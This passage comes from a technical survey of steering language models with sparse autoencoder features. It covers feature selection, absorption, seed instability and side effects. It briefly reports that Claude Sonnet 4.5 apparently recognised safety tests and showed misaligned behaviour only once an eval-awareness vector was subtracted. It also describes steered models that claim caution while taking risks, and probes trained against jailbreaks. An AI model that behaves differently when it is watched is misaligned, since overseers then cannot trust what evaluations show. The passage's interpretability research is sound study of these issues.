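Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could use the labels of its features to predict when those features are active. They also steered with 100 features from each SAE, scored the results with AXBENCH's method, and averaged the scores.

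They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE in every pair also steers better, and −1 if it always steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs. It was highest, at 0.54, among the SAEs with the fewest active features per token, and there was no reliable correlation among those with around 500 or more.

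Interpretability is therefore a weak guide to choosing an SAE. The result is less informative about choosing a feature within an SAE, because Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs. They did not test whether the best-labelled features in an SAE steer better than the rest.

They also proposed their own way to select features. They turn up one feature and measure the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

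where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest next tokens. Features that change $C_k$ the most, in either direction, become candidates for steering. The paper says that a lower $C_k$ means a more confident model, which is not generally true. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. This mistake doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.

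| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the gain calculated from these averages is about 30%. Some of the gain probably arises because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

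More interpretable SAEs did not gain more from feature selection, and the correlation between interpretability and gain was −0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. Their measure doesn't quite support this, because it is the percentage improvement over the same SAE's unselected features. An SAE that already steered well had less room to improve in percentage terms, however good its labels were.

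### One feature in different prompts

A feature with a strong effect may still have different effects on different prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. They took up to 64 prompts on which a feature was active, removed the feature from the SAE's reconstruction, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They measured these changes against the unedited reconstruction so that the SAE's own errors would not count as effects of the feature.

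This gives one list of changes per prompt. If the feature always does the same thing, these lists should point in about the same direction, so their average cosine similarity should be close to 1. If a feature instead affects "apple" on two prompts and "car" on two others, and these effects are perpendicular, then two of the six pairs of prompts have a similarity of 1 and four have 0, so the average is a third.

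Hoang and colleagues studied two groups of features. The first group was active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from a random list or applying a rule about invented creatures. Of these 239 features, counted separately for each task and SAE, only 3 had effects in a single steady direction. The second group helped determine which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 features in this group that were active on enough prompts, 25 had effects in a single steady direction. About a fifth showed some simpler pattern, usually spanning several directions.

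The result for copying makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. No fixed change to the output could do that, so steering with a fixed vector is unlikely to control copying, even if the feature is labelled accurately.

The result for countries casts less doubt on the labels. A feature for France might affect "Paris" in one sentence and "French" in another, which would fit its label even though the output changes in different ways. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural strength, whereas steering often adds them at several times their highest normal value. Steering might have more uniform effects, as it seemed to when Golden Gate Claude kept mentioning the bridge. Hoang and colleagues' experiment covers only one layer of one small model, so it can't show how common steady effects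 are elsewhere.

### Predicting how much force a feature needs

Developers normally find out how strongly to steer a feature by trial and error. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could estimate this strength in advance from the decoder directions. They selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and whose directions changed the model's output. For each, they tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the lowest that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

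The researchers measured how crowded each feature's surroundings were by averaging its cosine similarity to the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary. Features in crowded areas generally needed less force. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where −1 would mean that a more crowded feature always needs less force. It was −0.288 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and around −0.2 at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The relationship disappeared at a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and among the Qwen3 8B features that could reach the threshold.

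The likely reason is that steering with one feature also moves the model's activations along the directions of neighbouring features, and the effects add up when those neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

This complicates using steering to confirm a label. A feature may steer the model easily because of the effects of neighbouring features, and success is then weak evidence that the model uses this feature as its label describes.

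Crowding is also more useful for deciding which features to try first than for setting their strength. Khan and colleagues combined it with two other measures to predict the strength a feature needs, but the three together explained almost none of the variation. They studied only refusal, and their keyword test missed 34 of 80 refusals in a sample. They left open whether crowded features also cause more side effects.

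A feature's direction can match a concept's almost exactly even if the feature doesn't represent that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained an SAE on a toy model whose concept directions were known. The usual test, which ignores whether two directions point the same way or opposite ways, counted all 22 well-represented concepts as found. Two of the matches had cosine similarities above 0.999 by this test, but those features were never active when their concept was present. The toy model had represented pairs of concepts as opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one direction for each pair. Turning up one of these features would push the model towards the opposite concept.

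### Choosing and weighting many features

Researchers who steer with many features at once often choose the ones whose activity correlates best with the behaviour they want. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that choosing features this way does not give the best steering.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, looked into why. They gave models passages in which someone had replaced the correct answer to a question with a different one, and tried to make the models follow the passage instead of their memory. An earlier method, SPARE, chooses features by how much information their activity gives about whether the model will follow the passage, and can select more than 50 in one layer. On 200 practice questions, Zhang and colleagues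 found that steering with certain single features corrected more answers than steering with all the selected ones together.

They suggest that a strong feature can activate weaker ones in the same layer or later. The weaker features then correlate with the behaviour without contributing much to it, and steering with them mostly adds noise. To find the important ones, Zhang and colleagues:

- turn up each candidate feature on its own and record the five features in each affected layer whose activity rises most
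- draw an arrow from the candidate to each of these, and rank features by how many arrows they receive
- test the top-ranked features to find the layer where steering works best, then steer there and in earlier layers

For Gemma 2 9B, this left only 8 features. Across three models and two datasets, average accuracy rose from about 57% with SPARE to 67%. The 18% improvement in the paper's abstract is this gain in relative terms. More than half of the gain came from Gemma on one dataset, where accuracy rose from 43% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues attribute SPARE's low score there to a poor choice of layers, so that result isn't clear evidence that using fewer features helps. The average gain in the other five comparisons was 5.6 points.

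Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, keeps more features but calculates a weight for each. The method starts by measuring how often each feature is active on examples of the wanted text and on other text. If a feature is active with probability $p_A$ on one and $p_B$ on the other, and $m$ is the average of the two, the difference between them is

$$j = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_B)$$

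where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well the feature's activity distinguishes the two kinds of text. With logarithms to base 2, probabilities of 50% and 10% give 0.15, while 41% and 1% give 0.21. The gap is 40 points both times, but a feature that is almost never active on other text is a clearer sign of the wanted kind.

Morise then estimates how a steering vector would change the activity of every feature, by passing the vector through the SAE's encoder weights. This gives an approximate formula for the total divergence after steering with feature weights $z$, apart from a constant:

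$$\tilde J(z) = t^\top z + \tfrac{1}{2}z^\top Q z$$

The vector $t$ describes what a small push along each feature would do, and $Q$ accounts for overlaps and diminishing returns. Suppose two features have $t = (-1, -1)$, and $Q$ has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Either feature alone would get a weight of 1 and lower the divergence by 0.5. If both are used, each gets a weight of 0.56 and together they lower the divergence by 0.56, so the second feature adds little. A method that ranked features one at a time would miss this redundancy.

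In the main test, Morise steered models to write one of seven types of question about debate topics, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. Steering at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B with 100 features produced the intended type 95% of the time on average. An earlier weighting method reached 88% and prompting 82%, although prompting did better on two of the seven types. Morise reports the best result from many steering strengths tried on the same topics, which gives steering an advantage over a single prompt. The AI model that judged the outputs had also filtered the example questions used to build the vectors.

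Labels would have been a poor guide to some of the features that Morise's method selects. In a separate experiment on safer answers, Morise examined passages that activated the ten most influential features. Four had an obvious connection to safety, such as one that responded to the phrase "I cannot provide a". The other six responded to phrases like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

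### What a model reports and what it does

The way researchers test an edit can also make it appear to confirm its label. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with ordinary steering vectors from nine methods, rather than with SAE features. They applied each edit both while the model answered questionnaires about its attitude to risk and while it performed risk-taking tasks.

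Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking character changed the model's questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but did not change its behaviour more than random directions did in any of 40 comparisons. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the tasks changed its behaviour in all 16 comparisons but had no clear effect on its questionnaire answers. Vectors built from instructions for the task weakly affected both, and most of their effect on behaviour disappeared after the researchers removed directions linked to particular wording.

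The two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular. Kocielnik and colleagues added one and subtracted the other, which usually made a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse.

Many SAE steering tests measure whether a concept appears in the model's text. That is reasonable for a Golden Gate Bridge feature, but a feature labelled "risk-taking" or "honesty" could pass by making the model talk about the trait without changing how it behaves. A developer who wants to change the model's behavior has to test its behavior directly.

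### What a successful edit proves

Suppose a developer turns up a feature labelled "refusal" to a strength of 5, and the model then refuses far more of 100 test requests than before. This shows that adding the feature's direction at that strength is enough to make the model refuse more of those requests. It doesn't show that a strength of 2 or 20 would have the same effect, or that the model uses the feature when it refuses without steering.

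A change in behavior after steering with a feature may not show that the feature is special, because a large push in any direction can disrupt a model. Researchers can control for this by adding random directions of the same length at the same tokens. Khan and colleagues found that all 300 features they tested in Llama 3.1 8B raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points at some steering strength. They did not report steering with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the increase was specific to the features.

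Comparing an edit with random directions doesn't catch every misleading success. It can miss the kind that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023, in which an edit works through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. $x$ is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers don't use it. $y$ affects the answer but is 0 on all ordinary prompts. The direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), seems to represent the concept because the value measured along it rises and falls with $x$.

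If we take the activation (1, 0), from a prompt with the concept, and replace its component along this direction with the one from (−1, 0), we get (0, −1). The edit has changed $y$ and therefore the answer, even though $y$ has nothing to do with how the model normally handles the concept. Testing $x$ and $y$ separately would reveal the problem, but in a real model researchers don't know in advance how to separate them.

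Testing whether a feature is necessary by removing it also requires a control, because removing any active feature may do some damage. In one SAE, Hoang and colleagues found 9 features that were active on nearly every example of a task in which the model had to match words to labels given in the prompt. Removing all 9 reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing 9 other features with similar activity reduced it to 93.6% on average over 20 trials. The model depended on the 9 features as a group, but the experiment doesn't show that it needed each one.

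A test of whether a feature is necessary also has to account for other ways the model could produce the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that can still add after one set of its addition features is disabled, because it can use another set. They acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out such alternatives. One way to check is to remove suspected alternatives together. If the behaviour continues when either feature is removed but stops when both are, each can replace the other. This check matters more for suppressing a behaviour than for adding one, because a single feature can be enough to add it.

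## What sparse autoencoders miss or distort

Testing one feature carefully does not show whether the SAE learned the right features. Its dictionary can lack a concept, spread it over several features or combine it with another. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn quite different dictionaries. Each of these faults limits what an edit can change.

### Concepts without a feature

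An SAE leaves some things out because its training loss adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $v$ to an activation, perpendicular to everything else in it. Activating a feature for the concept removes $v^2$ from the squared error, so it lowers the loss only if $v^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, activating the feature lowers the loss when $v = 0.6$, since $v^2 = 0.36$, but not when $v = 0.4$, since $v^2 = 0.16$. Weak instances of a concept therefore tend to stay in the reconstruction error even when the dictionary has a feature for it. A rare concept may get no feature at all, because the dictionary has a limited number of features and one that helps once in a million tokens reduces the average loss very little.

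A good reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE has found the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from a language model's activations.

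Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used SAEs to break steering vectors for 950 concepts into features. The vectors came from four methods and five layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For every method and layer, the feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. One possible explanation is that the SAEs lack good features for these concepts. Another is that the steering vectors work by some means other than adding the concept. A third is that the SAE encoders decompose steering vectors incorrectly, because the encoders were trained on activations and steering vectors are not activations.

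### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAE features could identify harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The SAE classifiers used a weighted sum of only one or a few feature values.

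They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. To make the task harder, they added harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals.

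Smith and colleagues expected the SAE classifiers to do better than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, because using only a few meaningful features should leave less opportunity to learn accidents of the training data. But the linear probe scored about 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A classifier using a single feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

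Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did worse than the probe on the original activations by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error therefore contained some information about harmful intent. This is a problem for removing a concept, because an edit that adds the error back leaves that information in place.

The gap between the SAEs and the linear probe was partly due to the SAEs' training text. DeepMind had trained its original SAEs on the chat model's activations from ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, not from real conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations worked about as well, so Smith and colleagues recommend starting with an SAE trained on ordinary text and adding some chat data, which takes less compute.

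Using an SAE trained on a base model to edit its chat version adds another mismatch. Chat training changes the weights, so the same text can produce different activations. It also teaches behaviour that is rare in ordinary documents, such as an assistant refusing a request, so the SAE is less likely to have learned features for it. DeepMind's experiment measures the effect of the difference in text but not of the changed weights.

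The linear probe shows that some direction separates the two kinds of prompt, but the model might not use that direction. Gemma 2 may therefore have no clean concept of harmful intent for the SAEs to miss. Smith and colleagues point out that the label may depend on the judgement of the people who wrote the datasets, and may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts.

### One concept in several features

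Sometimes the dictionary contains a concept but splits it into several features, as Templeton and colleagues' larger SAEs did with San Francisco. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and examined the activation at the word itself ("tartan" in this example).

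In one SAE, one feature responded to words beginning with a capital L and another to words beginning with a lowercase l. A developer who knows about this kind of split can easily find both features and include them in the edit, so the split does little harm.

A more serious problem is that a general feature can stay inactive on cases it seems to cover. Another SAE had a feature for words beginning with S that was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this problem "feature absorption".

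The training loss is lower with a single combined feature than with separate general and specific ones. Let $c$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Whenever the word appears, the activation contains $c + s$. Two separate features can represent this exactly, with a penalty of $\lambda$ each, or $2\lambda$ in total. A single feature pointing along $c + s$ also represents it exactly, with a total penalty of only $\lambda$ if the general "starts with S" feature stays off. The older penalty on the sum of feature values also favors the combined feature, because its value is about 1.41, while the two separate features have values of 1 each, which add up to 2.

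Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with a toy model containing four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one concept occurred only in the presence of another, the broader concept's feature switched off whenever the narrower concept was present, and the narrower concept's feature combined the directions of both concepts.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether Gemma 2 2B relied on the "short" feature for the first letter. A linear probe they had trained to recognise words beginning with S gave an independent estimate of $c$. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on the word as the main feature usually was on other words, so the two contributed similar amounts along $c$. Removing the "short"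 feature had by far the largest effect on how strongly the model preferred "S" to other letters. When they first took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

Now suppose a developer wants to stop a model using the fact that a word begins with S. Imagine a dictionary that splits S by case, as the other SAE did with L, and also absorbs the letter into "short". Ablating only the lowercase feature would have these effects:

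| Word | Feature that supplies the first letter | First-letter information left after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| sun | Lowercase S | None |
| Sun | Capital S | All |
| short | "short" | All |

The developer could find the capital feature and ablate it too. The word "short" is harder, because zero-ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, and ablating the "short" feature would remove all of $c + s$, the word along with its first letter. Other words' features may have absorbed the letter in the same way. A developer who can estimate $c$ from labelled words could instead subtract the activation's whole component along it, which leaves $s$ intact and doesn't require an SAE.

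Absorption is less of a problem for edits that add a concept. In the toy model, the general feature's decoder direction still matched its concept exactly, so turning it up would have the intended effect. But turning up the "short" feature would also push the model towards words beginning with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Letter features tended to miss many words but give few false alarms in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse was true in SAEs with many. No setting matched the linear probe. The same reasoning applies beyond first letters, wherever one concept implies another. If a general deception feature were inactive on some kind of lie, ablating it would not affect lies of that kind.

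### Two concepts in one feature

Concepts that usually occur together can end up in the same feature even if neither implies the other. Suppose politeness and formality each add a perpendicular vector of length 1. One merged feature, pointing halfway between them, costs $\lambda$ when both are present, while two separate features cost $2\lambda$. When only one concept is present, the merged feature's best reconstruction leaves a squared error of 0.5, whereas a separate feature leaves none. Merging therefore gives a lower average loss if

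$$\lambda\, p_{\text{both}} > 0.5\, p_{\text{one}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is how often the two occur together and $p_{\text{one}}$ is how often exactly one occurs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they would have to occur together more than five times as often as apart. Merging also frees a place in the dictionary for something else.

A developer who turns up the merged feature to make answers more polite will also make them more formal, and no setting of that feature will change one without the other. With room for a third feature, the SAE could learn one for each concept and another for the pair, which would avoid both the error and the double penalty. But then ablating the politeness feature would leave politeness in place wherever the pair feature was active. These calculations show why an SAE might merge concepts, but they don't measure how often real SAEs do.

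### The same data, another dictionary

Training an SAE starts from random numbers generated from a chosen seed. If the SAE were uncovering a unique set of features in the model, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model, changing only the seed. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

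Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. The comparison paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between seeds.

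Shared features had better labels on average, but some features that appeared in only one SAE also had accurate labels, so unshared features can't all be dismissed as failures of training. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A developer who happened to train the other SAE would not have had this feature.

How much SAEs' features overlap depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of feature values overlapped more. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many separate minima that gradient descent can settle into. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*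 (2026) concludes that SAEs that behave similarly do not necessarily learn the same features.

Most of the unstable features may have little influence on the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. Features likely to reappear made most of the contribution to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

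Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features reflect structure that recurs across SAEs, but that each SAE divides differently. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both could reconstruct the points about equally well, but no direction in one would closely match any in the other. The effect of steering along one of these directions would depend partly on chance in the SAE's training, whereas removing the whole plane would have the same effect with either SAE.

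A developer could therefore train a second SAE and check whether the chosen feature reappears. Agreement between existing SAEs may be weaker evidence than it looks. Paulo and Belrose say DeepMind's team told them it initialised every SAE in its public Gemma collection with the same seed, so similar features at neighbouring layers were not found independently.

### Why DeepMind gave SAEs less priority

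After the results on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic SAE research. They based this decision partly on findings from other groups that SAEs performed poorly at unlearning and steering, while most clear successes involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE classifiers across many datasets and difficult conditions, such as unreliable labels, and found no consistent advantage over simple baselines.

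Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments don't test whether an SAE has decomposed activations correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because restricting a classifier to a few concepts need not make it more reliable on unfamiliar prompts. He would count poor reconstruction or blurred features against SAEs, but he thinks losing to an ordinary classifier mostly shows that the task didn't require looking inside the model. His objection is also a reason not to treat the harmful-intent result as a test of steering, since a direction that detects harmful requests very well may be useless for changing what the model does.

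Late in 2025, the DeepMind team made a broader change of strategy, giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and turning to problems with a measurable test of success. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* explains the change and gives the team's own SAE research as an example of what had gone wrong. For much of 2024, the team had judged its SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. But nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to become useful, or what a smaller error would make possible.

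In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite researchers' hopes that they would find cleaner directions.

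DeepMind's team still values SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as the features for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues discovered. Smith and colleagues also found a feature for question marks that helped them debug their data. It separated harmful from harmless prompts suspiciously well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. But once researchers know which concept they want to study, the team thinks they usually do better by building a dataset for it.

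### Can a concept be a direction at all?

Even an SAE with none of the faults above could still be the wrong tool if models don't represent concepts as directions. Hewitt (2026) challenges two assumptions built into SAEs: that moving further along a direction gives more of the same concept, and that adding two directions gives both concepts.

One researcher used gradient descent to train steering vectors that make a model produce a chosen kind of answer, such as text with negative sentiment, with a penalty for changing its predictions in other ways. One vector had four different effects at four strengths, which contradicts the assumption that a direction represents the same concept at every strength. He also found two vectors whose sum steers the model on an unrelated task, so adding directions doesn't always combine their concepts, as the second assumption requires.

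A few neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose a layer calculates

$$b(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 2)$$

where $\alpha$ is how far the activation extends along some direction. The result is 1 at $\alpha = 1$, but 0 at $\alpha = 0$ and at every value from 2 upwards. Three more copies, shifted to peak at 3, 5 and 7, would make the layer respond to one direction in four different ways. Similarly, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is 0 when either $x$ or $y$ is 1 and the other is 0, but 1 when both are 1, so a third effect can appear only when two vectors are added together. The models Hewitt steered may use quite different mechanisms.

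Hewitt sees no reason to consider differences in means or SAE features more natural than the vectors he found by searching for strange effects. Averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, he argues, and vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better. He invites anyone who objects that his vectors are less natural to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition rules them out.

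His reply doesn't establish how often ordinary features behave like this, and there is evidence that the assumptions hold approximately. Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear map to the effects of many steering vectors, and its predictions were accurate enough to produce better vectors for most of their topics. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. His results are most worrying for edits that push a feature far outside its normal range or combine several features.

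### Neurons as an alternative

In October 2026, Goodfire's Cammarata argued that researchers had turned to SAEs because of a mistake about neurons. The famous examples of superposition came from an early image model, in which single neurons seemed to combine unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of this apparent mixing to the model's design and weak research tools. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

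His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he examined these two sides separately. About 90% of the sides had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

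According to Cammarata, many responses that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the final neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also warns that his percentages depend on the threshold below which an activation is ignored, and on what counts as a single job.

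In November, Tigges and colleagues tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons based on experiments on them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Strong activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

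These results are less impressive when measured by the number of neurons a model needs rather than the share. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues also left untouched an expert in their Qwen model that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%, still more than the original 7.8%.

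Shone and Dunlap make a narrower claim than Cammarata, based on what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They agree that facts are distributed over many neurons, but found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

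Using the model's own neurons as the dictionary avoids some faults of SAEs. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change with a new seed as SAE features can. There is also no reconstruction error, because the MLP's output is exactly the sum of the neurons' contributions, plus a bias if there is one. But when a fact is distributed over dozens or hundreds of neurons, turning off one leaves the others working, and the same problem arises when a concept is split over many SAE features.

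Neurons may also be a poor basis for editing the residual stream, where activations combine the outputs of attention and many MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not among neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, evidence that neurons are clean doesn't show that the residual stream has a simple decomposition, so something like an SAE could still be useful.

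### What better training might fix

The mismatch with chat models is the easiest fault to reduce, since DeepMind closed part of the gap with some further training. Absorption also seems to depend on the training method. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the loss, had made substantial progress on it. Many features that are active on more than about a tenth of all tokens seem uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty to discourage such frequent features, which largely eliminated them and only slightly worsened the reconstruction.

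Larger dictionaries can represent more of the missing concepts, but they also encourage splitting, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs trained with different random seeds had less overlap in their features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that how well an SAE reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is for other tasks.

Some problems would remain no matter how well an SAE was trained. If later layers respond differently to a direction at different strengths, or use it differently from prompt to prompt, a fixed vector can't have a consistent effect. If the model represents a concept with a circle or a larger space, there is no single correct direction for the SAE to find, though an edit could combine several directions. Smith and colleagues caution that it is extremely hard to tell in advance which faults are fundamental and which can be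 fixed.

How broad a feature should be also depends on the edit. One feature for the letter S is enough to suppress every word that begins with it, but an edit that affects only capitals needs separate features for uppercase and lowercase S. A fixed dictionary could include all three, but only if the loss did not penalise the overlap between them.

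## Side effects of feature steering

Even when an edit produces the change its label describes, it can change other things about a model's answers. These side effects take four forms:

- The text becomes less coherent. It may repeat a phrase, drift off the subject or never end.
- The model gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic.
- Related concepts change too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mention that steering a model to be more concise can also make it seem less expert.
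- The intended change appears where nobody wants it. A model steered to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

### Where side effects come from

A strong edit can do damage through its size alone. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer. If an edit adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and just as long, the sum is 1.41 times as long as the original, so rescaling shrinks the original activation to 71% of its former strength. If the added vector is twice as long, only 45% remains. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that steering vectors often need to be about as long as the activation or longer. Xu and colleagues suggest that later layers also decode the unusual activations that result less reliably.

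Overlap between decoder directions spreads the change to other concepts. An edit of strength 100 moves the activation 2 units along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.02, but 30 units along one with a similarity of 0.3. The effect then depends on what the later layers respond to. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change in a later feature $j$ as

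$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d$$

Here $d$ is the decoder direction, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $\phi_j(h)$ is how active the later feature is at activation $h$. The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ points in the direction that increases this feature fastest. If $d$ partly lines up with the gradients of many later features, the edit changes all of them. The gradients also vary with $h$, which may be why Hoang and colleagues found so few features with the same effect on every prompt.

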